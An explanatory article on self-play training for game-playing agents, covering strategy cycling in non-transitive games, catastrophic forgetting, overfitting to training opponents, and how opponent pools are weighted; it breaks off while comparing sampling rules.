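# Strategy cycling, forgetting and overfitting to training opponents in self-play

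## What self-play is and three ways it can fail

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against copies of itself. The program can therefore learn without human teachers or records of expert play. Most modern versions use reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a reward such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Researchers have applied self-play to checkers, backgammon, chess, Go, poker and video games, and some of the resulting agents play better than any human.

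Such an agent can still lose to a weaker or older opponent. It may be cycling among strategies that beat one another in a ring, as rock, paper and scissors do. It may have forgotten how to beat a strategy it once beat. Or it may have overfitted to its training opponents, so that it plays well only against them. These failures have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another.

### The training loop

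Self-play improves a policy (or strategy), which is a complete rule for choosing actions in a game. "Always throw rock" is a policy for rock-paper-scissors. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training goes round like this:

1. The trainer picks an opponent, holds its weights fixed, and has the learner play a batch of games against it.
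2. A learning algorithm changes the learner's weights so that choices which led to wins become more likely.
3. The updated network replaces the old opponent, or the trainer saves a frozen copy of it, a checkpoint, and adds that to an opponent pool, the set from which later opponents come. A network saved after its 200,000th game is a checkpoint; ten such copies make a pool of ten.
4. The trainer picks the next opponent and the loop starts again.

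*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fits a wide range of methods into roughly this loop. Much of the difference between them is in how they pick opponents. In naive self-play, which the survey calls "vanilla", the opponent is always the latest version, so version 10 trains only against version 9. In fictitious self-play, version 10 would train against versions 1 to 9 equally often.

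Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described an early form of self-play. He split his program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula for scoring board positions after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program usually set the largest coefficient in Alpha's formula to zero, on the theory that Alpha was stuck. Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta received its formula, to guard against a lucky win. This was an early form of gating, the practice of making a new version pass a test match before it enters the self-play loop.

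The backgammon program TD-Gammon, described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), used one network to choose the moves for both sides. The network started from random weights, and early games could last thousands of moves. Given only the raw board position, the best network reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. A later version, with hand-designed features and a short look-ahead search, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Pollack and Blair used an even simpler training method, which to their surprise worked rather well. Their champion network started with every weight at zero, played a slightly mutated challenger, and changed its weights if the challenger won.

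AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind (2017) announced, ran the same loop at a much larger scale. According to Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, it played 25,000 games in each iteration, searched 1,600 simulated lines before each move, and sampled training positions from the latest 500,000 games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it played better than the earlier AlphaGo. Plaat credits much of that speed to the gradual rise in difficulty, since the learner starts against another beginner and its opponent improves at the same pace as it does.

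### Measuring a policy

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent, so the best response to "always rock" is "always paper". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are at equilibrium when each chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

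Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win against a policy on average, beyond the value of the game (what each side earns when both play perfectly, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors). Suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best reply is "always paper", which wins half of the games, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25, compared with 1 for "always rock" and 0 for an even mixture of the three moves. Nobody can compute the best response in a game as large as Go, so researchers train an attacker against the frozen policy instead. The attacker's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might have won more.

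A strategy with low exploitability may not score highly against poor players. In rock-paper-scissors, the even mixture only breaks even on average against "always rock", while "always paper" would win every game.

A win-rate matrix records the results of every agent or checkpoint against every other. Here is one for rock-paper-scissors, with a tie counted as half a win:

| Score of row against column | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors |
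|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Always paper | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always scissors | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Even mixture | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Elo squeezes such a table into one number per player. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score: on the scale that chess uses, a lead of 200 points predicts about 76%. The formula, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write it, is

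P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))),

where f is the rating and α sets the scale. A formula that depends only on a difference of ratings cannot express a ring. Every row in the table above averages 50%, so all four policies end up with the same Elo and the formula predicts an even match for each pair. Six of the results in the table are in fact 100% or 0%.

The matrix keeps the pairwise results that Elo discards, and researchers use it to check that training has made an agent stronger. *BRExIt* (2022), a paper on agents that model their opponents, describes creating three Connect4 test opponents of increasing strength by freezing one agent after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 games of self-play. The copies played one another, and the resulting matrix showed steady improvement. This is good evidence about those three copies but weaker evidence about the game as a whole. As Balduzzi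 and colleagues point out, someone who has only seen rock play paper will conclude that paper is simply better. Similarly, an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that includes agents nobody has encountered yet.

### What naive self-play takes for granted

At each step, naive self-play trains the learner only to do better against its latest version, in the hope that these improvements accumulate. Balduzzi and colleagues point out the implicit assumption that if version t+1 beats version t, it also beats every earlier version.

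The assumption is sound in some games. Suppose each policy has a single skill level and only the difference in skill decides the result, as in the Elo formula. Then any change that raises the score against one opponent raises it against all of them, and the choice of opponent affects only how much the learner can learn from each game. The learner already beats a far weaker opponent nearly every time, so small changes to its weights make no visible difference. An opponent at its own level gives the clearest signal. Naive self-play is a sensible method for such a game because the latest version is always at the learner's level.

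The reasoning fails in non-transitive games, where A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Examples include rock-paper-scissors and the disc game, a continuous relative of it. In such games, the latest version of the learner can win every game against its predecessor and still be no better than it was three versions ago.

Samuel's records contain the opposite mismatch. In the last seven games of his first test series, Alpha won two and lost five against Beta, yet by then people were describing the program as a better-than-average player. Beta was a recent copy of Alpha, so their score measured the gap between two versions of one program. To find out how well the program played checkers, Samuel compared its choices with the moves that masters recommended and tested it against people.

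### Three histories behind one loss

Suppose a learner throws scissors and loses to a player who always throws rock. Anyone can beat this player by throwing paper, so why did the learner lose?

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner trains by naive self-play and can hold only one fixed throw at a time. It starts with rock, moves to paper because paper beats rock, then to scissors because scissors beat paper, and then back to rock. This is called cycling. Any learner with that restriction will cycle in this game, even with a perfect memory, because every fixed throw loses to another. A learner that could mix its throws could settle on playing each equally often at random, which would break even on average.

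Illustrating forgetting takes a slightly richer game, in which each player shows a card before throwing. Rock players always show red and paper players always show blue, so a policy of throwing paper against red and scissors against blue beats both. The learner meets red-card players first and learns to throw paper. Then the trainer sends only blue-card players. The learner shifts towards scissors, and because the same weights determine its reply to both colours, it shifts towards scissors against red as well. When a rock player returns with a red card, the learner throws scissors and loses. It has forgotten the correct reply to red, which it could have kept while learning the reply to blue.

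If the learner in the same card game trains only against blue-card opponents who play paper, it can win every game by throwing scissors whatever the card. It then keeps throwing scissors when a red card appears. This is opponent overfitting. No training opponent ever gave the learner a reason to learn what red means, so it has not lost a skill. Self-play can fail this way even though its opponents change all the time, since they all descend from one learner. Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, a self-play program might explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks consistent when it plays itself. In TD-Gammon's training, dice pushed the program into positions it would not have chosen.

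All three histories end with scissors losing to rock, so the result of the match cannot tell them apart. Two further questions can.

| Failure | Did an earlier checkpoint reliably beat this opponent? | Can one policy beat all the opponents concerned? |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Yes | No |
| Forgetting | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent overfitting | No | Yes |

Answering the question about earlier checkpoints takes little compute if they were saved, because it only requires playing each one against the opponent that caused the loss. Answering the question about a single policy takes more, because it requires training a new agent against old and new opponents together. If that agent learns to beat them all, the game did not force the loss. If it fails, the cause may be the game, but it may also be a network that is too small or a training run that is too short.

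The joint test also has to include every strategy in the cycle. A player who throws paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time beats both "always rock" and "always paper" on average. An experimenter who tested only those two would conclude that a winning policy exists and would diagnose forgetting. But the same player loses to "always scissors" by an average of a third of a point per game.

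Diagnosis usually starts with a matrix of win rates between checkpoints. In small games, *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) found that almost all checkpoints from naive self-play alternated between winning and losing against earlier and later ones. Such a pattern shows that training cycled without making progress, but not that the game made cycling unavoidable, because three mediocre players can beat one another in a cycle while a good player beats all three.

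A successful fix also doesn't show which failure occurred. If putting old opponents back into training stops the losses, the cause could have been forgetting or cycling. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains the 20% as protection against "strategy collapse", in which the agent forgets how to play varied opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its last version. This describes forgetting, but the same sentence cites work on cyclic strategies. *BRExIt* also credits a pool of past versions with preventing both forgetting and cycling.

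A natural way to test for overfitting is to play the agent against several opponents that are about as skilled as its training opponents but played no part in its training. Several are needed because a single new opponent may just be a better player. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports on an agent that trained against only one baseline opponent and beat it by an average of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches. It lost 0.7 to 14.3 against an agent with the same configuration that had trained with self-play. The paper attributes this loss to overfitting to the baseline, which is probably right, but the self-play agent may also have been much stronger overall. Matches against several other agents near the baseline's level would show how much of the gap comes from that difference in strength.

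## Why strategies cycle in non-transitive games

Unlike forgetting and overfitting, cycling can be forced by the game itself. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case because skill doesn't matter in it. In most games, better players usually win, but some styles of play have an advantage over others at the same skill level. Predicting whether self-play will cycle in a game requires knowing how much its outcomes depend on skill and how much on the matchup between styles.

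### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Balduzzi and colleagues describe a game by a function φ(v, w), the result for policy v against policy w. A positive number is a win for v, a negative number is a loss, and zero is a tie. For Go, φ could be v's probability of winning minus one half. The game is zero-sum and both players choose from the same policies, so φ is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the players flips the sign and φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

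Every function of this kind splits into two parts:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

The rating f(v) is v's average result against the whole population of policies. The transitive part of a result between v and w is the difference in their ratings, f(v) − f(w), and the cyclic part, c, is the remainder. For any policy, c averages zero over all opponents, so a policy that does better than the ratings imply against some opponents does worse than they imply against others. Every win is another policy's loss, so ratings average zero across the population. The average of f(v) − f(w) over all opponents w is therefore f(v), which is v's average result, so c must average zero.

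Here are two small games, each with three policies. In both, A averages +1, B averages 0 and C averages −1, counting each policy's tie with itself.

| | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating difference, both games | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Cyclic part, first game | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Result, first game** | **+2** | **+2** | **+1** |
| Cyclic part, second game | +3 | +3 | −3 |
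| **Result, second game** | **+4** | **+4** | **−1** |

The first game has a cyclic part but no cycle, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C. Such games are usually called *transitive but not additive*, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are often of this type. In the second game, the cyclic part is larger than the rating gap between A and C, so C beats A and the three policies form a cycle. The ratings are the same in both games, so the cycle can't be detected from them.

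The split also depends on which policies are in the population. Suppose half of a rock-paper-scissors population throws rock, a quarter throws paper and a quarter throws scissors. Paper then has a rating of +0.25 and scissors has a rating of −0.25, so the game appears to involve skill even though it doesn't.

### A game that is all cycle

The disc game is the simplest continuous game with nothing but a cyclic part. Each policy is a point in a disc of radius 1, and the result is

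φ(v, w) = v2w1 − v1w2,

where v1 and v2 are the coordinates of v. (This is what the matrix in Balduzzi and colleagues gives. The expansion printed next to it has the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction of the cycle.) A policy beats any opponent that lies less than half a turn clockwise from it, and it wins by most when the gap is a quarter turn. The policy at the centre ties with everyone.

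Suppose naive self-play starts at (1, 0) and finds the exact best response each time. Against (1, 0) a policy v scores v2, so the best response is (0, 1). Against (0, 1) it scores −v1, so the best response is (−1, 0). The next two best responses are (0, −1) and then (1, 0), where training began.

| Opponent of the latest version | Result for the latest version |
|---|---|
| One step back | +1 |
| Two steps back | 0 |
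| Three steps back | −1 |
| Four steps back | 0 (the same policy) |

Real learners improve by small steps instead of jumping to a best response. The direction in which v's score against w rises fastest is (−w2, w1). In naive self-play the opponent is a copy of v, so a step of size η gives

new v = (v1 − ηv2, v2 + ηv1).

The step is at right angles to the line from the centre to v, so the learner rotates around the centre. It also drifts outwards. The squares of the new coordinates sum to (1 + η²)(v1² + v2²), so each step multiplies the distance from the centre by √(1 + η²).

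This drift matters because a policy's exploitability equals its distance from the centre. A learner that starts 0.1 from the centre with η = 0.1 turns about 5.7 degrees per step and completes a cycle in about 63 steps, ending 37% further out. It reaches the edge after 463 steps in total. Although it has beaten its predecessor at every step, its exploitability has risen from 0.1 to 1. With η = 0.01, the learner still cycles but drifts outward by only about 3% per cycle.

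### Training against the average of the past

In the disc game, φ is linear in the opponent's coordinates, so a policy's average result against a pool of opponents equals its result against one opponent at their average position. The average of the four policies in the loop above is (0, 0), and no policy can score more than zero against it. A learner that trains against all four equally therefore gains nothing by repeating the loop.

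Fictitious self-play breaks the cycle earlier than this. After the policies (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average opponent is (0.5, 0.5), and the best response to it is about (−0.71, 0.71). That policy beats both earlier ones by 0.71. Naive self-play would pick (−1, 0), which beats (0, 1) by 1 but ties with (1, 0).

From then on, the average moves towards the centre. Each best response adds a step of length 1 at right angles to the sum of the coordinates of all policies already in the pool, so by Pythagoras the squared length of that sum grows by exactly 1 each time. After n policies the sum has length √n, and the average is 1/√n from the centre, which is 0.1 after 100 policies and 0.01 after 10,000.

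The newest policy, however, stays on the edge with an exploitability of 1 and keeps turning, though more slowly each time. Its first full turn takes 17 steps, the second 37 and the third 56. Only the pool, played as a random mixture, becomes hard to exploit, so a developer who deploys the latest checkpoint loses that benefit. To keep it, the developer has to draw a policy from the pool for each game or train a network to imitate the pool's average.

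The pool also has to keep its old policies. If it holds only the last two, the learner settles into a loop of length six instead of four. In general, best responses to the last m policies can cycle forever with length 2(m + 1), so a larger window may only lengthen the loop.

### Payoff tables as sums of disc games

*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) explains that any table of results from a symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of disc games. Each policy gets one pair of coordinates per disc, and its result against an opponent is the total of their results on all the discs. The coordinates come from the real Schur form, a standard way of factoring an antisymmetric table into two-by-two blocks, each of which acts as a rotation. A table of n policies needs at most n/2 discs. The factoring also ranks the discs by importance, so keeping only the first few gives the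 closest approximation possible with that number.

Rock-paper-scissors can be represented on one disc, with the three throws 120 degrees apart. A game of pure skill also needs only one disc. If each policy v has coordinates (1, f(v)), where f(v) is its rating, the disc formula becomes f(v) − f(w), the difference in ratings. These points lie on a straight line that does not pass through the centre. More generally, policies on a single disc have a consistent order as long as their convex hull does not contain the centre.

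*On the Limitations of Elo* also shows that the same disc game can look cyclic or transitive depending on which players are in it. For example, if three policies are on the edge of the disc at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the second beats the first by 0.5, the third beats the second by 0.5, and the third beats the first by 0.87. With only these three policies, the game looks transitive.

Lechon-Alonso and colleagues apply the method to 800 randomly drawn players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. To get a zero-sum result, they put two types of player in one evolving population and measure how likely each is to take it over. One disc accounts for 90% of the variation in the table, and the next two add 6% and 2%. On the first disc, seven recognisable strategies form a cycle that includes always cooperating, always defecting and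 tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A table that looks confusing can therefore have a lot of structure, but only three numbers define each of these players, so a simple table is less surprising here than it would be for neural networks with millions of weights.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Splitting a table into parts reveals little about where in the game the cycles are. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) predict that games people play for enjoyment have the most cycling among policies of intermediate skill, and little among the weakest and strongest. If the policies are stacked by skill, with the width at each level showing the amount of cycling, the stack is shaped like a spinning top.

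The reasoning is that players of middling skill have many styles, each with its own weaknesses. A chess opening may do well against some replies and badly against others without making its user better overall. Stronger players have fewer weaknesses, so style decides fewer of their games. There are also few styles at the lowest skill level, because it is difficult to lose to almost everyone and there are few ways to do it.

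Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that very long cycles exist in many games, using an artificial construction in which each policy signals an identity number through its opening moves. The players look up both numbers in a fixed table to see who should win, and the designated loser lets the other win. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one very long cycle. In tic-tac-toe, policies can signal 47 identities while both a win and a loss are still possible. In Go, each player can place stones on their own half of the board, and the order of the placements can encode about 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies.

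A learner rewarded for winning would be unlikely to invent a policy that resigns because of a number. The proof shows that extensive cycling is possible among mediocre policies, but it doesn't show that ordinary mediocre players cycle this way. It also doesn't establish that the top is narrow. Among tic-tac-toe players that search a fixed number of moves ahead, the guaranteed cycle length drops quickly as the search gets deeper. This suggests a narrow top, but the guarantee is only a minimum, so long cycles of some other kind could still exist.

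### Measuring the top

To look for the shape in actual results, Czarnecki and colleagues introduce Nash clustering:

1. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the table of results. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly.
2. Put every policy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster.
3. Remove those policies and repeat with the rest until none are left.

For example, suppose we add to rock-paper-scissors a "master" policy that beats all others and a "novice" policy that loses to all others. The first cluster contains only the master, the second contains rock, paper and scissors, and the third contains only the novice. The cluster sizes of 1, 3 and 1 form a small spinning top. A cluster's position in the order represents skill, and its size represents non-transitivity. If both sides mix their policies optimally, an earlier cluster always at least ties with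 a later one, but an individual member of the earlier cluster may still lose to a member of the later one.

Cluster size is an imperfect measure of cycling because policies that all tie with one another, such as perfect tic-tac-toe players, end up in the same cluster even though none of them beats any other. Czarnecki and colleagues also count three-policy cycles, which avoids this problem.

They studied nine games. Eight were small enough to simulate cheaply: Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, 3×3 Hex, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses. Trying every policy was out of the question, because even tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 of them. Instead they built 2,000 players per game from standard search programs:

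- Some looked between 0 and 9 moves ahead, and others ran 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated games before each move.
- Some searched for ways to lose, in order to fill in the bottom of the top.
- Each setting came in 50 versions with different random seeds.

Every pair played twice, with each player going first once. Removing players with identical results left about 1,000 in a typical game. The ninth game was StarCraft II, played by 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

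All nine games showed the predicted shape, with the largest clusters at middling skill, but some games made for study did not. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as skill rose. Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, behaved similarly. This casts some doubt on the idea that the shape belongs to games people enjoy, since people enjoy full-sized poker. Hidden information may explain the difference, because it forces even the best player to mix strategies, but StarCraft II also hides information and still showed the predicted shape.

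### How many opponents a pool needs

If the hypothesis is right, it affects how large an opponent pool should be. Suppose that, among the five policies above, the learner always finds the weakest one that beats its whole pool. If the pool holds only rock, the learner cycles through the three throws and never discovers the master. The learner escapes this cycle if the pool holds both rock and paper, because only the master beats both.

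Czarnecki and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for games with strict layers, in which every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one. Suppose each new policy must beat every policy in the pool, and then replaces the oldest. The new policy cannot come from a layer below the pool's best member, and it can come from the same layer only until the pool contains that entire layer. A pool as large as the widest layer still ahead is therefore always big enough. A smaller pool may also be enough, since two opponents were sufficient to get past a layer of three in the example.

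The guarantee is of no practical use as a training recipe for real games. All members of a cycle must sit in the same layer, so if Go had strict layers, its widest would contain at least 2^1000 policies. The guarantee is still useful for showing that, above the widest level, a learner needs fewer opponents as it gets stronger. Imitating human games or searching ahead before each move can start a learner at a higher level. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights but used search from its first game, which may partly explain why fairly simple self-play worked so well for it.

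A pool's variety matters as much as its size. If it contains a whole Nash cluster, any policy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster, but this isn't guaranteed if the pool has only ten near-copies of rock.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested different pool sizes on the tables they had collected. A simulated learner started with a pool of the weakest policies and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest policy that beat the pool on average. With small pools, the learner cycled. Beyond a certain pool size, which varied between games, it reached the strongest policies in almost every case. A pool of one was enough in a game of pure skill, but no pool size was enough in the disc game. The learner picked each new policy from a finished list instead of training a network, so it could not forget or encounter a policy outside the list.

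### Whether the top really narrows

This evidence is weakest for very strong policies, which are the ones that large self-play systems are supposed to produce. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, so a program that looks nine moves ahead plays it perfectly, and the sample reaches the real top of the game. But nobody has a perfect player for full-sized Go. Also, the sampled players at any setting run the same program and differ in their random seeds, so a style that the program never produces is missing at every level. Strong players who all come from one method could look like a ladder for the same reason that three policies from one part of the edge did in the disc game.

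Crowding may also explain some of the spinning-top shape. Czarnecki and colleagues built a random game in which each result is the difference in skill between two policies plus a random term for that pair. The random term is as large for strong policies as for weak ones, so style matters equally at every level. The game still produces a spinning top because most of its policies have close to average skill, and a larger group of policies has more chances to contain a cycle. They present this game as a model of the games they have in mind. Because of crowding, a narrow top in a sample is weak evidence that strong players have few styles, since the sample may just contain few strong players.

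The StarCraft II sample has its own bias, which Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge. AlphaStar's later agents trained to beat its earlier ones, which never learned to defend against them. The lower part of the StarCraft II spinning top therefore reflects how the agents were trained at least as much as it reflects the game.

Human games are a useful check because people don't all share one search program. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) objects that the earlier sample consisted entirely of artificial players, and that a chess engine limited to a shallow search is a poor imitation of a weak human. In more than a billion recorded games from two online chess servers, Sanjaya and colleagues also found a spinning top. Non-transitivity peaked at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where there were the most players. They take this as a sign that cycles hold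 players back at that level, but the overlap alone doesn't establish the direction of causation. In a simulation based on their tables, larger pools again did better. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

These results make it much more likely that the wide middle is real. They are weaker evidence about the top, since the best human chess players are well below the best programs. A policy can also break the pattern by being weak in general but strong against one opponent. This could not happen if the layers were strict, but it has happened in Go, where an adversarial program that loses to amateurs beats a superhuman one.

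### Whether training enters a cycle

Knowing every cycle in a game is not enough to predict whether a particular training run will enter one. In the disc game, for example, a learner cycles around the centre unless it starts exactly there, in which case it stays put.

The path a learner follows also depends on how it represents its policy. The same small change in a network's weights may move the policy a long way on one part of the disc and hardly at all on another. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that two learners can therefore follow different paths in the same game. The rotation derived above assumes a learner that adjusts its disc coordinates directly, which no real network does.

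A learner may be unable to complete the circle. Suppose its network can only express policies on the edge of the disc between 0 and 60 degrees. Naive self-play moves it up to 60 degrees, where it stops. Each checkpoint beats all the earlier ones, and the final one beats every other policy the network can express, but it loses by a full point to a policy at 150 degrees.

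## Why networks forget, seen as continual learning

When a learner forgets how to beat an old opponent, the cause must lie in its training, because the game never requires it to forget. Continual learning is the study of how a program can learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Researchers in that field call this loss catastrophic forgetting and have written about it since at least 1989. Self-play is also a series of tasks if each opponent counts as one.

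### What the gradient leaves out

Let θ stand for the learner's weights and φ(θ, w) for its average result against opponent w. If q_t(w) is the share of games that the trainer gives to opponent w at step t, training tries to raise

J_t(θ) = Σ q_t(w) φ(θ, w),

where the sum runs over all opponents. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPL*, write this objective as one average inside another. The inner average covers everything random within games against one opponent, and the outer average covers the draw of the opponent. The learning algorithm moves the weights in the direction that raises J_t fastest, which is the gradient:

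∇J_t(θ) = Σ q_t(w) ∇φ(θ, w)

Once the trainer stops picking an opponent, that opponent's share is zero and its term drops out of the sum. The gradient then carries no information about how a change in the weights affects play against that opponent. In naive self-play, only the term for the latest version remains.

While the opponent is frozen, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, because the opponent always answers a given position with the same reply, or with the same odds of each reply. Changing the opponent changes the problem, so *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* describes self-play with a growing pool as training on a changing distribution of problems. The distribution can change in steps, as in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), where the trainer draws one frozen opponent from a pool at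 the start of each game, so the mixture of opponents stays constant until a new checkpoint joins.

### How learning one reply damages another

A missing term would do no harm if the network kept its knowledge of each opponent in separate weights. It usually doesn't. Suppose the weights take a small step of size η along the gradient for a new opponent. The result against an old opponent then changes by approximately

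η ∇φ(θ, old) · ∇φ(θ, new),

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. If the sum is negative, the learner gets worse against the old opponent. If it is positive, the learner improves against an opponent it is no longer playing, which *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) lists as backward transfer, the opposite of forgetting.

A network with two weights, b and u, is enough to show the damage in the card game described earlier, where players with red cards throw rock and players with blue cards throw paper. The network's input, card, is 0 for red and 1 for blue, and the network computes z = b + u × card. It throws scissors with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and otherwise throws paper.

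Suppose training against red cards has left the weights at b = −3 and u = 0. The network throws paper 95% of the time and scores about +0.9 per game against rock. It then sees only blue cards. For a blue card z is b + u, so every training step raises b and u by the same amount. By the time the network throws scissors at blue cards 95% of the time, b has risen to 0 and u to 3. But for a red card z is just b, so the network now throws scissors at rock half of the time, and its average score against rock has fallen to 0.

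The network could have represented both replies, since b = −3 and u = 6 would give the right throw 95% of the time on either card. Coding red as −1 instead of 0 would also have prevented the forgetting, because z for a red card would then be b − u, which stays at −3 throughout. Forgetting therefore depends on both the training opponents and how the network represents its inputs. In a large network, nobody chooses that representation by hand, and it changes during training.

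A few red cards among the blue ones are enough to repair the damage. If one game in ten still has a red card, b rises at first because the blue games dominate. But as the reply to blue becomes reliable, the gradient from the blue games shrinks towards zero, while the gradient from the red games remains and pulls b back down.

### How long old games count

Some systems learn from stored games as well as new ones, so old opponents continue to affect the gradient for a while. AlphaGo Zero trained on a sliding window of its latest 500,000 games, which spanned 20 iterations and about a tenth of all the games in its three-day run. If a style of play disappeared from new games, its share of the training data would fall linearly to zero over 20 iterations.

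Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that many self-play projects use, makes a few passes over each batch of games, then discards it and collects a new one. After the opponent changes, the training data therefore no longer includes the earlier games that would help the network keep its old skills.

A longer window keeps more games played by weaker versions of the learner, whose moves and results may be a poor guide to what the current version should do. The learner also can't tell from a stored game what would have happened if it had replied differently, but it can find out if it stores the opponent and plays it again. One alternative to a sliding window is a fixed-size memory in which every game since the start of training is equally likely to be kept. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) cites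 earlier work in which this simple rule gave decent results. However, recent games make up less and less of the memory as training goes on.

### Where self-play departs from ordinary continual learning

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of the problem. A model learns tasks T1 to Tn in order, and while it learns each one it must retain the earlier ones without access to data from later ones. Many benchmarks also block access to earlier tasks. In *MEAL*, a set of cooperative kitchen tasks by Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025), agents train on each task for a fixed number of iterations and can never return to it.

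In self-play, the learner's current weights determine its next opponent, so forgetting can change which task comes next. Once the learner in the card game has forgotten its reply to red cards, showing red and throwing rock becomes a winning strategy again. If self-play rediscovers that strategy, the learner relearns the reply and the strategy disappears again. The checkpoints would then beat one another in a cycle, even though one policy beats every opponent involved. If self-play doesn't rediscover the strategy, the weakness remains, and training doesn't reveal it because the opponent is a copy of the learner with the same weakness. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), a study of two competing PPO agents, the self-play win rate didn't reveal that the agents had become worse against outside opponents.

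Self-play also has an advantage over most continual learning, because a checkpoint and the rules of the game reproduce an old task exactly, and the learner can play as many new games of it as the trainer wants. Kaplanis and colleagues object that storing every past agent may not always be possible and that training time grows with the history. Training time is usually the more serious problem. A network with ten million weights takes about 40 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so a thousand checkpoints fit on an ordinary disk. But playing a hundred games against each checkpoint takes 100,000 games, and the learner needs to keep playing them.

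Many continual learning methods need to know when one task ends and the next begins. Self-play often has no such boundary, since the opponent changes a little with every update. With a pool of checkpoints, the trainer knows which opponent is playing, and *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* suggests giving the learner a label for that opponent. A learner that relies on the label would struggle against a new opponent that has no label.

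### Sampling from a growing pool

The most direct remedy is to keep old opponents in the training objective by drawing some opponents from a pool of past checkpoints. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* gives the latest checkpoint a fixed probability p and splits the rest evenly among the older ones. OpenAI Five also mixed past versions with its latest one, but each past version's chance of selection depended on a running estimate of how much the learner could still learn from it. Fictitious self-play splits all games evenly among the checkpoints. Storing checkpoints takes little space, but games against old opponents replace games against current ones. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that agents in fictitious self-play waste time on opponents too weak or too strong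 to teach them anything, and instead uses a rule that favours harder opponents.

Even sampling is less even than it looks. Suppose one checkpoint joins the pool in each round, and the trainer then draws one opponent uniformly. In round n, each of the n checkpoints has probability 1/n. Checkpoint k is available from round k onwards, so after N rounds its expected number of draws is

1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N ≈ ln(N/k).

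With N = 1000, the trainer draws the 500th checkpoint about 0.7 times and the first about 7.5 times. (The logarithm gives 6.9 for the first checkpoint because the approximation is loose for very small k.) If we replace the sum over checkpoints with an integral, the oldest fraction x of the pool receives x(1 − ln x) of all games. The oldest 10% therefore get a third of the games and the oldest 19% get half, although these early checkpoints play almost at random.

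*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* describes this bias and proposes a correction called δ-Limit Uniform, in which δ sets how much of the early history to exclude. With nothing excluded, the weight of checkpoint e in a pool of M is

1 / (M(M − e)²),

and dividing by the sum of all the weights gives its probability. The factor M is the same for every checkpoint and cancels, so the probability falls with the square of a checkpoint's distance from the newest end of the pool. If the newest checkpoint counts as one step back (at zero steps the formula would divide by zero), it gets 61% of the games in a large pool and the ten newest together get 94%.

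With the correction, nearly every checkpoint has the same expected number of draws, about one, because its chance of selection depends almost entirely on its age. The problem is that those draws come soon after the checkpoint joins the pool. The table compares both rules with a compromise that weights each checkpoint in proportion to its number in the pool.

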